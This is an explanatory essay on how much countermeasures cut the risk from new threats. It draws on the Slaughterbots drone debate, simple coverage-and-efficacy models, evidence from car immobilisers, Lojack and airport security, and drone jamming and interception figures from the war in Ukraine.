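# When a countermeasure reduces the risk from a new technology, and when it does not

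## The argument that a threat is minor because defences exist

A countermeasure is any device, practice, rule or medicine that makes an attack less likely to succeed or less harmful. Examples include door locks, vaccines, software updates and laws that restrict the sale of dangerous chemicals. When a new technology gives criminals, terrorists or hostile states a new way to do harm, someone will usually argue that the danger is small because a countermeasure exists. Often the countermeasure does exist, but whether the danger is small also depends on money, law, place and time, and on what attackers do next.

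Experts on small armed drones have argued over this inference since 2017, and both sides put their reasons in print.

### The dispute over *Slaughterbots*

In November 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, released *Slaughterbots*, a fictional film of about eight minutes. It premiered at a United Nations meeting on conventional weapons. In the film, a chief executive shows an audience a palm-sized drone that finds and kills people without a human pilot, and boasts that nothing can stop it. Unknown attackers then use such drones against politicians and students. The idea came from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who wanted a treaty against weapons that select and attack people on their own. Russell recalled in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in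 Science and Technology, that he had decided slide presentations would not win the argument.

In an interview for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Crowder (2017) asked Russell whether he believed the executive's boast. Russell replied that a salesman would naturally say that, but he largely agreed, saying that "to my knowledge, there aren't any effective countermeasures". He knew of a Navy laser that could bring down one fairly large drone at a time, but suspected that it would fail against a very large swarm. He said that the Defense Department had looked for effective defences for more than a decade and that he had heard of none, though he knew nothing of classified work. Crowder suggested that defenders could send up swarms of their own. Russell accepted that this was possible, but pointed out that the defending drones would have to be ready almost everywhere an attack might come.

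The best-known rebuttal came from Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who led the working group behind the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), published in *IEEE Spectrum* and excerpted by his think tank, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), praises the film as propaganda but rejects it as an argument for a ban. Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) reprints his list of the film's assumptions: that governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no effective defence against them exists, that governments cannot keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists, and that terrorists can carry out large coordinated attacks. He rated these as "questionable, at best, to completely fanciful".

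"Every military technology has a countermeasure," he wrote, and the American government was already working on ways to shoot down, jam or ensnare small drones. He wrote that "something as simple as chicken wire" could defeat the drones in the film.

Both claims could be right, because Scharre and Russell meant different things by "effective". Scharre was considering whether anything can stop such a drone at a place where the defence is present, and a sheet of chicken wire in the right spot probably can. Russell was considering whether anything can stop a great many of them wherever they turn up. Scharre's overall verdict also did not depend on chicken wire, since three of his four objections concerned what governments and terrorists would do.

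Russell and three co-authors, Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark, replied in January 2018. Their main concern was scale, and they still found it plausible that autonomous weapons could become weapons of mass destruction. They called the idea that an unregulated arms race would make people safer "at best, wishful thinking". Scharre answered about a week later in CNAS's *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018). He observed that people who agree on what is technically feasible can still disagree about how institutions will react to it, and that much of this dispute was about institutions. Non-state groups had just attacked a Russian air base in Syria with 13 homemade drones and an oil tanker in the Red Sea with three remote-controlled boats. Scharre expected more such attacks, larger and more autonomous, but thought it unlikely that these groups would reach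 a scale that deserves the label "weapons of mass destruction".

A year later, in Breaking Defense's *Genocide Swarms & Assassin Drones* (2019), Scharre said that a bigger threat gives more people an incentive to invest in countermeasures, which is a reason to expect defences to keep up. The incentive is real, but it grows after the threat does. The reporter added that a mass drone attack might work only once, like the hijackings of 11 September 2001, but those hijackings killed nearly 3,000 people.

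Russell's own remedy, a treaty, is also a countermeasure. He told Crowder that chemical weapons are easy to make, and that the convention against them succeeds because it keeps large quantities off the market. Scharre objected that a ban would not stop terrorists from making crude robotic weapons. Each man saw the same gap in the other's remedy, which is that it works where it applies but does not apply everywhere.

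### Whether anyone can defend a whole city

Felix Choussat, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, returned to the question in July 2026, after years of heavy drone use in Ukraine. Choussat (2026) accepts much of what Scharre said. Armies use countermeasures daily, and about three quarters of some types of drone never reach their targets. The leak rate, or share of attacks that get past the defence, is then about a quarter for those types, but Choussat still thinks drones have been decisive in the war.

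He mainly argues that defences against small autonomous drones can work locally but are hard to extend over enough ground, especially in residential areas. Nets shelter only what lies beneath them. Walls weaken the energy pulses that some weapons use to disable electronics, and buildings block the clear line of sight that interceptors need. Shooting over an inhabited street endangers residents. Interceptors can also cost much more than the small drones they destroy. All these defences must be in place before an attack, which gives attackers time to study them.

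Interceptors, unlike nets, also need localisation, which means finding, quickly enough to act, where an attack is coming from or happening. Small drones are hard to localise because they look much like other small things in the air. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, quoted in Scientific American's *Drone-on-Drone Combat in Ukraine Marks a New Era of Aerial Warfare*, explained that operators can tune air defences to notice smaller objects, but the equipment will then pick up every passing bird.

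Choussat argues his case in an essay, and nobody has tested a city's defences against the attack he fears. His argument about coverage is the stronger part because it rests on facts about streets and buildings that hold for any attacker. His forecast that rogue states, and perhaps terrorists, will acquire such swarms is a guess about what people will do, and readers who discussed the essay online criticised it.

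Several critics pointed out that terrorists have had rifles and trucks for decades and use them at a roughly known rate. If a truck is deadlier and simpler, a new and harder option may not add much. Choussat answered that drones would let an attacker threaten far more people with a small payload, which matters most to a weak state that wants a deterrent. Others doubted that a terrorist group could do the necessary engineering and repeated testing in secret, because intelligence services catch complicated plots more often than simple ones. Scharre had expressed much the same doubt eight years earlier. These objections may well be right, but they concern how many attacks will happen and don't weaken the claim about coverage.

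One reader did challenge the argument about coverage. An attack on the scale Choussat describes needs a large consignment of drones, and most countries already control the goods that cross their borders. The drones also have a short range. A defender could therefore inspect cargo and place its best equipment on the approaches to large towns instead of protecting every street. This seems to me the right way to attack the argument, since it reduces the number of places that need protection. The reader conceded, however, that towns on a coast or a border would stay exposed.

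Readers also argued over Russell's old problem of drones against drones. Choussat thought a defender would need many more interceptor drones than the attacker has, or better ones, because an attacker can send all its drones to one spot while the defender's are spread out. One reader agreed but still thought interceptors could be useful, because they might not have to fly as far as attacking drones and could therefore be cheaper.

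### What the argument leaves unsaid

The argument that the risk is low because chicken wire would stop an attack depends on several further claims. Someone must pay for the wire. The law must allow the defence, which matters little for wire but a lot for jammers and guns. The defence must be in the right place before the attack comes. It must also keep working after adaptation, meaning a change in the attacker's method in response to a countermeasure.

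The computer-security researcher Weaver made some of these points before Scharre's rebuttal. In *‘Slaughterbots’ and Other (Anticipated) Autonomous Weapons Problems* (2017), he noted that the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, was funding ways to protect military convoys from swarms, but that nobody was making a comparable effort for civilian places, where the requirements are harder to meet. Police there cannot simply open fire with lasers or bullets. Stray rounds should annoy or injure people rather than kill them, a million-dollar system is extremely expensive, and equipment carried in police cars cannot be secret. Weaver wanted the government to fund many small research projects at once, so that factories could produce defences quickly when they were needed. He believed that the threat was real and that defences were possible, but he was worried because those defences did not yet suit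 the places that would need them.

### Coverage and efficacy

A small model shows how much these conditions matter. Coverage, or c, is the share of possible targets where the countermeasure is in place and working. Efficacy, or e, is the chance that the countermeasure stops an attack where it is in place. Suppose that an attack on an unprotected target always succeeds, and that attackers pick targets at random. An attack then runs into the countermeasure with probability c, and the countermeasure stops it with probability e. The attack fails with probability c × e, so it succeeds with probability

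1 − ce

With coverage of 0.8 and efficacy of 0.9, 28% of attacks still succeed (1 − 0.8 × 0.9), even though a manufacturer could truthfully advertise that the device stops nine attacks in ten. Of those 28 percentage points, 20 come from attacks on targets that do not have the device.

Assuming that attackers choose targets at random can overstate a countermeasure's effect. An attacker who can see which targets lack protection, and does not care which one to hit, succeeds every time, however good the device is. Moving to less protected targets instead of giving up is called displacement. It is rarely complete, because targets differ in value. Someone set on attacking one building gains nothing from hitting an unguarded one across town, and a defender who protects the most valuable places first will push attackers towards places where they do less damage.

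The formula gives the odds for a single attack, but total harm also depends on the number of attacks. If attacks become cheap and triple in number, the expected number of successes is 3 × 0.28, or 0.84 times what it was before anyone had the device, so most of the benefit is lost. If attacks rise to more than about 3.6 times their old number, the expected number of successes is higher than it was before the device.

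The table starts from the same coverage and efficacy and changes the assumptions.

| Case | Calculation | Successful attacks (undefended level at the old number of attacks = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage 0.8, efficacy 0.9, random targets | 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 | 0.28 |
| A perfect device, same coverage | 1 − 0.8 × 1 | 0.20 |
| The same device, installed everywhere | 1 − 1 × 0.9 | 0.10 |
| Attackers adapt and efficacy falls to 0.5 | 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 | 0.60 |
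| Half the attackers can pick unprotected targets | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.28 | 0.64 |
| Attacks triple, random targets | 3 × 0.28 | 0.84 |
| Attacks triple and half the attackers can pick | 3 × 0.64 | 1.92 |

Even in the bottom row, the device is worth having, because the figure would be 3 without it. A defence can work even though the danger has grown. People who disagree about this are often comparing the present with different baselines, either the same world without the defence or the world before the threat.

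The model overstates the risk in one respect because it treats the number of attacks as fixed, when some attackers will give up if their chance of success falls from certainty to 28%. It understates the risk in another by treating every successful attack as equally harmful. A 28% leak rate is not reassuring for a weapon that could kill thousands in a single attack.

### Deployment lag

Coverage takes time to build. The deployment lag is the time between a countermeasure becoming available and being in place. If a danger lasts T years, the countermeasure becomes available after a years, and the lag is L years, then the countermeasure protects against it for the last T − a − L years.

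Suppose a danger lasts ten years, and a countermeasure arrives after two, takes five more to install and works only once fully installed. Only the last three years are then protected. If attacks come at a steady rate, and the installed defence has the coverage and efficacy used above, the average chance that an attack succeeds over the decade is (7 × 1 + 3 × 0.28) ÷ 10, or about 78%. Installing the same device in one year would reduce the average to about 50%. With an installation time of eight years or more, the protection would come too late. Installation is usually gradual, and if coverage climbs evenly over the five years, the average is about 60%.

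Protection also ends earlier when attackers adapt. If they need two years to find a method that beats the finished defence, protection lasts two years instead of three.

Scharre's remark about incentives is relevant here, because if money for countermeasures follows the threat, a is unlikely to be zero. Choussat recommends that governments invest in defence and try to limit the spread of these weapons now, because such policies work only before the threat arrives. In AI policy, the "adaptation buffer" is the time between a dangerous AI capability first appearing and becoming widely available. A one-year buffer is enough for a countermeasure that takes six months to install, but helps little with one that takes five years. Experts disagree about which case is normal for AI-enabled attacks.

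### The cost of stopping one more attack

Money limits coverage, and it also decides whether a defence can survive a long contest. The cost-exchange ratio is what the defender spends to stop one attack, divided by what the attacker spends to launch it. Choussat mentions the United States spending millions of dollars to intercept drones priced in five figures. If a single interception costs a million or more, the ratio is above ten. The defender's spending includes misses, so an interceptor that costs $900 and hits nine times in ten costs an average of $1,000 per attack stopped. Against a $500 drone, the ratio is two.

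In 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a programme to develop defences against nuclear missiles. His arms control adviser, Paul Nitze, set out three conditions for deploying such a system in a speech in February 1985. It had to be effective, able to survive an attack on itself, and "cost effective at the margin", meaning that adding more defence had to be cheap enough to leave the other side no incentive to add more missiles.

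"At the margin" in Nitze's test means comparing the cost of adding one more warhead with the cost of cancelling it. Suppose the Soviet Union could add a warhead for one unit of money and the United States needed three units to cancel it. For every ten units the Soviet Union spent, the United States would have to spend thirty or accept a thinner defence, so the Soviet Union would have good reason to keep building. If cancelling the warhead cost half a unit, extra warheads would be a waste of money. The cost of developing the defence does not count, so a system that was very expensive to develop can pass if each additional interceptor is cheap. A system that was cheap to set up can fail once the attacker sends more than it can handle.

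The broader notion of the offence-defence balance compares the cost of an attack with the cost of defending against it. Defence can be worthwhile even when the balance is unfavourable, because the defender also cares about what the attack would destroy. After Ukrainian drones struck Russian air bases in June 2025, *The Ramifications of Ukraine's Drone Attack* (Schneier, 2025) compared about $35,000 worth of drones with $7 billion worth of bombers and other aircraft. This comparison of the price of an attack with the price of its targets differs from the cost-exchange ratio, but it explains why an air force might sensibly spend a hundred times as much as the attacker. A rich defender can sustain such a ratio for a while if attacks are few.

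Fixed defences complicate the calculation, because the owner pays for every protected site and the attacker pays only for the sites attacked. A country with 1,000 sites that protects 800 of them at $10,000 each spends $8 million. With 20 random attacks and an efficacy of 0.9, the equipment stops about 14 attacks, at more than $550,000 each. With 2,000 attacks, it stops 1,440 at about $5,600 each, if it can cope with the load. So Scharre was right that a growing threat makes defence a better buy. But an official who must decide whether to spend the $8 million before the attacks begin sees the higher cost per attack stopped, or no attacks at all.

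## Engine immobilisers: a defence that cut car theft, and the cars left without one

An engine immobiliser is an electronic device that stops a car from starting unless the right key is present. The driver only has to take the key out to activate it, and most owners do not know that their car has an immobiliser. Carmakers began fitting them around 1990, at first mainly in expensive models. Car theft was rising steeply in Europe at the time, and in November 1995 the European Union adopted a directive that required an immobiliser in every new passenger car sold from October 1998. In the Netherlands, the share of new cars with an immobiliser rose from about 20% in 1994 to 100% in 1998.

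The rule did not apply to older cars. For years afterwards, cars of the same model with and without immobilisers were on the same streets, so researchers could measure how well the device worked and how many thieves switched to older cars.

### Measuring the fall in the Netherlands

In *The Engine Immobilizer*, van Ours and Vollaard (2013), two economists at Tilburg University, used Dutch records of stolen cars from 1995 to 2008 to calculate theft rates for 24 common models. Manufacturers made the immobiliser standard at different times. The Volkswagen Golf had it from 1995 and the Ford Escort only from 1998, so the economists could separate its effect from the effects of a car's model, age and year of manufacture, and of the calendar year. Simply comparing new cars with old ones would have been misleading, because a car's risk of theft changes with age whatever equipment it has. The economists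 also considered whether other improvements could explain the results, but central locking and car alarms spread too gradually to explain a sudden drop.

In the working paper, cars with an immobiliser had an estimated theft risk 72% below that of comparable cars without one. Part of this gap arose because thieves turned to the older cars, whose risk rose by 26% once protected versions were on sale. After allowing for this displacement, the economists estimated a net fall of 46%. The published version, *The engine immobiliser* (2016), lowered the estimate to 40%.

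The lower figure is the better one to use, because the working paper's estimates are changes in the logarithm of the theft rate, which the economists read directly as percentages. That is accurate only for small changes. Converted properly, the 72% gap is about 51%, the 26% rise in thefts of older cars is about 30%, and the net fall of 46% is about 37%. The displacement estimate is also imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from roughly no rise to a rise of about two thirds.

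The immobiliser's efficacy was therefore closer to a half than to the nine in ten of the earlier worked example. It also worked best for the cars least at risk. Theft fell about twice as much for the two cheapest classes of car as for the others, and for executive cars, which thieves stole most often, the estimated effect was too small to distinguish from zero. Van Ours and Vollaard's explanation is that different cars attracted different thieves, and that people who wanted a quick ride home gave up while professionals who stole cars to sell were more persistent.

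Thieves were slow to adapt to the immobiliser. Van Ours and Vollaard found that it was still about as effective in cars built ten years after it became standard, even though requiring the same device in every car gives thieves a strong reason to defeat it. Professional thieves eventually found a way round it, but their method took preparation and technical knowledge that casual thieves lacked.

### Waiting for half the cars

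The British evidence comes from the Home Office, the interior ministry. In *Reducing criminal opportunity*, Morgan, Shaw and colleagues (2016) compared seven countries where immobilisers first appeared in ordinary cars between 1989 and 1992. They estimated that half of all vehicles had one by 2000 in England and Wales, Scotland, the Netherlands, Sweden and Australia, and by 2006 in the United States and Canada. Reaching that halfway point therefore took between eight and 14 years.

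In the five years before the halfway point, recorded thefts fell by 33% in England and Wales, barely changed in the United States, and rose by 9% in Sweden and Australia. Over the next five years they fell in all of these places, by between 34% and 46%. Thefts in Australia kept rising until 2001, and Morgan and colleagues think this was because thieves could still find enough unprotected cars to cancel out the early gains.

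This comparison is weaker than the Dutch study because it has no control group, and car theft was falling in some of these countries for other reasons. In England and Wales, car theft peaked in 1993, when fewer than 5% of vehicles had an electronic immobiliser, and burglary fell at about the same time. Morgan and colleagues tentatively credit immobilisers with a quarter to a half of the drop in vehicle theft there. They also found that some of the remaining offenders turned to burglary and robbery, which harm victims more than the theft of a parked car does.

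Coverage can grow much faster when the defender controls every unit already in use. Apple introduced an activation lock for stolen iPhones in 2013, and almost 80% of iPhones had it within three months. Over the following year, recorded thefts from the person in England and Wales fell by 24%, after rising by 7% the year before.

### The Hyundai and Kia surge

The United States never required immobilisers. *The great American car crime decline*, a preprint, describes laws that gave carmakers incentives to improve security, and finds that theft of cars with immobilisers fell by 80% compared with a matched group of cars. Most manufacturers fitted immobilisers anyway, but Hyundai and Kia lagged behind.

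Immobilisers were standard on 26% of Hyundai and Kia's 2015 model lines, compared with 96% for all other makers combined, according to *Reductions in Hyundai and Kia comprehensive losses* (2025) by the Highway Loss Data Institute, a non-profit that collects claims data from American insurers. For 2011 models, Carrier Management (2024), an insurance trade publication, reports 17% for Hyundai and Kia and 92% for other makers.

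Before 2020, the rate of theft claims for Hyundais and Kias was close to the national average, which stayed below three a year per 1,000 insured cars. The cars were just as easy to steal in 2019 as they were later, but claims surged after thieves learned that they lacked immobilisers. HLDI attributes the surge partly to instructional theft videos on social media. HLDI (2021) estimated that the rate of theft claims for the two makes was more than 30 times higher in 2021 than in 2019 in Wisconsin, and more than ten times higher in Colorado. At the worst point, the cars most at risk had more than 37 claims a year per 1,000.

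Most new cars sold in America by other makers had immobilisers, but the gap was still easy to exploit because thieves could tell from the badge on the bonnet which cars probably lacked one.

In February 2023 the two companies began offering a software update for some of the affected cars. An updated car that has been locked with its key fob will start only with a key in the ignition. It also gets a window sticker to deter thieves. *Anti-theft software tamps down viral theft trend targeting Hyundai, Kia vehicles*, a news release from HLDI's sister body, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, gives the first results. Updated cars had 53% fewer theft claims than eligible cars without the update, and 64% fewer thefts of the whole vehicle.

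HLDI lowered these figures to 46% and 52% using data to the end of 2024. It adjusted for factors including the model, the state and the driver's age, but owners who take the trouble to get an update may also be more careful about where they park. Vandalism claims were 50% higher among updated cars. HLDI says thieves probably damaged these cars while trying and failing to steal them, so stopping the theft does not save the owner from all of the loss.

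By December 2024, 41% of eligible Hyundais and 40% of eligible Kias had received the update, or about 2.6 million of 6.5 million cars. TribLive, a Pennsylvania news site, reported that the companies had given a figure of about 60% earlier that year. The two figures may not conflict, because HLDI's total includes cars that have since been scrapped. Among Hyundais still insured in December 2024, the share ranged from 42% in Wyoming to more than 60% in Minnesota and the District of Columbia. The District also had the highest theft rate in HLDI's analysis, so some owners evidently responded to the risk.

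Updated cars still had a high rate of theft claims. HLDI suspects that this is partly because the update relies on drivers locking the car with the fob, and many use the switch on the door instead. The immobilisers that European law required work however the driver locks the car.

If 40% of eligible cars have the update and it cuts their thefts by 46%, thefts among all eligible cars should fall by about 18%. They fell by about 70% between the peak in mid-2023 and December 2024, and the software cannot directly explain most of that. In HLDI's statistical model for Hyundai, the theft rate fell by about 62% between July 2023 and December 2024 with the update and the mix of cars held constant, so cars without the update were also stolen less often. HLDI thinks that thieves may have lost interest in the two makes as word of the update spread, in which case the software contributed more than 18%.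 The fashion for stealing these cars, which began with online videos, may also have faded by itself, and the claims data cannot separate the two explanations. Even after the decline, the eligible cars had 10 or 11 theft claims a year per 1,000, more than three times the national rate.

### A defence that thieves cannot see

Unprotected owners can benefit from a defence by design as well as by luck. Lojack is a small radio transmitter hidden in a car. When the owner reports a theft, the police switch the transmitter on remotely and follow its signal. Thieves cannot see which cars have one, so it makes stealing any car in that city riskier without making the car that carries it less likely to be stolen than others.

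Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt studied Lojack's spread through American cities after 1986 in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (1998). They found a sharp fall in car theft in central cities and a smaller one elsewhere in the same states, with little change in other crimes. *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that every three units installed in central cities prevented about one theft a year. Police recovered 95% of stolen cars that had Lojack, compared with roughly 60% of all stolen cars, and made arrests three times as often.

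This effect is surprisingly large for a device that, by Ayres and Levitt's estimate, was typically in fewer than 2% of registered vehicles after five years in a market. Their explanation depends on thieves who steal many cars. If 2% of cars have a hidden transmitter, a thief who steals 50 cars in a year has a 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, chance of taking at least one car with Lojack, compared with 2% for a thief who steals one car. Rare, hidden protection can therefore deter someone who plans to repeat the crime and fears arrest, but would do almost nothing against an attacker who plans to strike once. Morgan and colleagues thought it unlikely, at least at first sight, that such a rare device had started the nationwide fall in American car theft after 1991.

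In a later experiment in Mexico, Lojack was advertised instead of kept secret, so thieves could know which models to avoid. Ford had exclusive use of the device there, and from 2001 it fitted it free of charge in selected new models in four states. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, used insurers' records of individual thefts from 1999 to 2004 and found that the theft risk of protected cars fell by 48%, or about 119 fewer thefts a year. Thieves took about 22 more cars a year of the same models in states without the programme, which offset roughly 18% of the reduction. He found no clear sign that thieves switched to other models, which suggests that many of them were supplying a market for particular parts.

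Because it was publicly known which Mexican cars had the device, thieves avoided them, a benefit that American buyers of Lojack did not get. But this also left other Mexican owners worse off, while Lojack had benefited other owners in America. The immobilisers that Van Ours and Vollaard studied fall somewhere in between, because thieves could not see the device but could guess from a car's age whether it had one. Cars built just before the device became standard had lower theft rates than older ones, perhaps because thieves mistook them for protected cars.

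### Metal detectors and hostage-taking

Car thieves often gave up when they met a better defence, but terrorists in the 1970s and 1980s seem to have done so far less often. American airports installed metal detectors in 1973, and hijackings fell sharply over the next three years. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) used quarterly counts of international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988. It found that the detectors reduced hijackings and incidents involving diplomats, but that kidnappings, other hostage-taking and assassinations increased. Fortifying embassies led to fewer sieges in the long run, but more assassinations. *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, from Enders's university, the University of Alabama, describes the switch from hijackings to other complex attacks as one for one.

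A 2006 review by Cynthia Lum, Leslie Kennedy and Alison Sherley combined five studies of airport security. According to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department database of evaluated programmes, tighter security led to about six fewer hijackings in each period studied and about seven more attacks of other kinds, and the combined effect was not statistically significant. Four of the five studies used data from 1968 to 1988, so they concern an older kind of terrorism and are probably not independent tests. Counting incidents also gives a kidnapping the same weight as the seizure of a full airliner, so the detectors may have reduced harm without reducing the number of attacks.

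Displacement this complete is unusual. Morgan and colleagues cite a review of 55 crime-prevention studies in which 33 found some displacement and none found that it cancelled the whole benefit. In a second review, of 102 interventions, 26% of the studies found displacement and 27% found that crime fell among unprotected neighbours. But very few of the studies in these reviews checked whether offenders had moved to a different type of crime, as the hijacking studies found they had.

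The attacker's aim probably accounts for much of the difference. Someone who steals a car to get home gains little from kidnapping a person instead, but a group that wants publicity or concessions can get them from several kinds of attack. Sandler (2003) argues in *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism* that terrorists often strike less-watched targets when the authorities guard the likely ones. His figures suggest that this also happens between countries. No international terrorist attacks took place on American soil in 1998 or 2000, but there were 111 attacks on American interests elsewhere in 1998 and 200 in 2000.

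If a share d of the prevented attacks is displaced to other targets, the net reduction in the earlier formula falls from ce to ce(1 − d). In Mexico d was about 0.18, so most of the reduction remained. For metal detectors d was close to one, so almost none of the reduction did, at least in the number of attacks. For the hidden Lojack d was negative, because the device also prevented thefts of cars that did not have it.

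### Who has to act

These defences reached very different shares of their targets, and the main reason was who had to do something.

| Countermeasure | Who had to act | Coverage reached |
|---|---|---|
| Activation lock on iPhones | Apple, through a system update | Almost 80% of iPhones in three months |
| Immobilisers in the Netherlands | Carmakers, by law | From about 20% to 100% of new cars in four years, and almost 90% of all cars by about 2010 |
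| Immobilisers in the United States | Carmakers, by choice | Half of all vehicles by 2006 (Morgan and colleagues), or a third of all cars by about 2010 (van Ours and Vollaard) |
| Hyundai and Kia update | Each owner, through a dealer | About 40% of eligible cars in just under two years |
| Lojack in American cities | Each owner, by buying it | Typically under 2% of vehicles after five years |

Owners had reasons not to buy anti-theft devices themselves. Ayres and Levitt estimated that an extra Lojack unit in a high-crime area brought society benefits worth up to 15 times its cost, but the buyer received less than a tenth of them, so few people will pay for one. Van Ours and Vollaard found little sign that immobilisers protected other people's cars in this way. They blame people's tendency to neglect precautions against rare losses. Requiring manufacturers to fit immobilisers avoids both problems,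 but cars already on the road are covered only as owners replace them. Morgan and colleagues found only one place where large numbers of owners added immobilisers to existing cars, Western Australia, where the government first subsidised the work and later made it compulsory.

Requiring a device in every car is worthwhile only if it costs less than the harm it prevents. Fitting immobilisers in 34 cars, at about 50 euros each, prevented one theft, so each theft prevented cost about 1,700 euros. The estimated harm from a car theft is about 5,000 to 12,000 euros. But this calculation started from a theft rate of about one car in 200 each year. If thefts had been ten times rarer, preventing one would have cost about 17,000 euros, more than the harm it avoided. Putting a device in every possible target of a rarer attack is therefore worthwhile only if the device is much cheaper than an immobiliser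 or the attack does far more damage than a car theft.

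## Jamming, fibre-optic drones and cheap interceptors in Ukraine

Most car thieves could not invent a way around the immobiliser, but armies can develop answers to countermeasures. Since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Russia and Ukraine have each redesigned their drones to get past the other's defences, and redesigned their own defences in response. Near the front, pilots steer small drones into vehicles and soldiers. Farther from the front, Russia sends larger long-range drones at Ukrainian cities, power stations and factories.

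### Why jamming depends on a link

The pilot of a small attack drone, often several kilometres away, usually steers it by radio while watching video from its camera. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies, so the drone cannot pick out the commands or the pilot loses the picture. Jamming became the main defence against these drones because one jammer can protect a vehicle from every drone on the frequencies it covers, and it needs no ammunition.

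The jammer also benefits from being close to the target. A radio signal weakens with the square of the distance it travels, so a jammer one kilometre from the drone delivers a signal 100 times stronger than a pilot transmitting with equal power from ten kilometres away. Pilots can switch to other frequencies, but the jammer can respond by spreading its power over a wider range. This weakens its signal on each frequency and may cut off its own side's drones as well.

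Radio jamming does not affect fibre-optic drones, which trail a very thin glass cable that carries commands and video as light. Russian units began using these drones in large numbers in 2024, and Ukrainian units followed. The Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, cites the Ukrainian radio expert Serhiy Beskrestnov, who observed that carrying the cable would reduce the range and warhead of one Russian model, though it would still reach targets up to 20 kilometres away.

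Drones can also work without an operator. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes a Russian drone called the V2U. Ukrainian technicians examined captured V2Us and found a computer able to run AI software that recognises targets, but no parts for an operator link. CSIS concludes from this, and from how the drones behaved in combat, that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous weapon.

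If jamming stops a share e of radio-controlled drones, and a share f of all drones have no radio link, then jamming stops a share e(1 − f) of all drones. For example, a jammer that stops 60% of radio-controlled drones stops only 36% of all drones once 40% of them fly without a radio link. The jammer is still worth having, because without it the attacker could go back to radio-controlled drones, which are cheaper and carry more explosive.

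Both armies therefore kept their jammers and added shotguns, machine guns and nets over supply roads. These restored some effectiveness because they work on any drone, however its pilot steers it, but each protects only a small area.

### The long-range drones

The Shahed-136 is an Iranian propeller-driven drone that carries a warhead of about 50 kilograms and can fly hundreds of kilometres to a fixed target. Russia first used it in Ukraine in September 2022 and now builds its own version, the Geran-2. The early drones had no link to an operator, so satellite navigation was the only signal Ukraine could jam.

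CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* describes how Russia adapted its drones to jamming. Ukraine's monthly interception rate rose from 77% in February 2024 to 97% in May. What appears to be a Russian technical report from later that year attributed this to a flaw in a navigation antenna. Russian and Chinese suppliers released a series of antennas that resisted more interference, including several new versions in 2025 alone. Russian engineers also added cameras and radio links so that operators could redirect the drones in flight. Jamming became less effective but remained useful. Early in 2026, a Ukrainian Air Force official said it could still neutralise nearly half the drones in some night attacks.

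According to Kyiv Dialogue's *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol. VII*, only 21 drones got past Ukraine's defences in all of December 2024, thanks to mobile gun teams and networks of acoustic sensors. By the time the report came out in 2025, 20 to 40 were getting through every day.

### Launches multiplied by the leak rate

The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, publishes monthly counts based on Ukrainian reports. The table uses the 2025 figures from *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026).

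| Month in 2025 | Launches | Hits | Leak rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 2,629 | 90 | 3.4% |
| February | 3,904 | 102 | 2.6% |
| March | 4,198 | 377 | 9.0% |
| April | 2,422 | 379 | 15.6% |
| May | 4,003 | 714 | 17.8% |
| June | 5,438 | 760 | 14.0% |
| July | 6,297 | 723 | 11.5% |
| August | 4,128 | 680 | 16.5% |
| September | 5,643 | 737 | 13.1% |
| October | 5,298 | 989 | 18.7% |
| November | 5,447 | 826 | 15.2% |
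| December | 5,131 | 886 | 17.3% |

Hits equal launches multiplied by the leak rate. In November, Russia launched 5,447 drones with a leak rate of 15.2%, which gives about 826 hits. In December it launched 6% fewer drones, but the leak rate rose to 17.3%, so hits rose by 7% to 886.

The formula also shows how damage can increase even when defence improves. Between April and July the leak rate fell from 15.6% to 11.5%, but Russia launched 2.6 times as many drones, so hits nearly doubled, from 379 to 723. Ukraine would have had to cut the leak rate to 6% to keep hits at April's level. The result is the same over a longer period. *Alabuga's Production Rate of Shahed 136 Drones* (Albright, Anokhin and Faragasso, 2024) estimated that about 14% of Shaheds got through up to May 2024. The average for 2025 was slightly lower, at 13.3%, but with 54,538 launches that meant 7,263 hits.

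The table overcounts hits. In every row, "hits" equals launches minus interceptions, so it includes drones that crashed without hitting a target and that nobody claimed to have intercepted. CSIS's *Russia's Intense Air Campaign in October* also puts the hit rate at 15% to 20%, but such estimates rely on Ukrainian reports, so this is not independent confirmation.

Decoys, by contrast, can make the leak rate for armed drones look too low. Russia sends cheap drones alongside the Shaheds to distract and exhaust the defenders, and they made up about 40% of launches in the last quarter of 2025. Anokhin also divides the hits by the number of armed drones alone, which raises December's leak rate from 17.3% to 28.9%. The higher figure assumes that no decoy got through. If decoys got through as often as armed drones, the rate for both was 17.3%. The true rate for armed drones is probably between the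 two figures.

The monthly averages also hide large differences between places. The biggest attacks had some of the lowest leak rates. On the night of 26 December Russia launched 519 drones and 25 got through, or about 5%, while on some days with only 100 to 200 launches, 40% to 50% got through. Anokhin attributes this mainly to distance. Many smaller attacks strike cities near the front or the border, such as Kharkiv and Sumy, where the drones are in the air for less time. Large attacks go deeper into the country, and one of their purposes is to use up Ukraine's ammunition so that Russia's more expensive missiles have a better chance of getting through.

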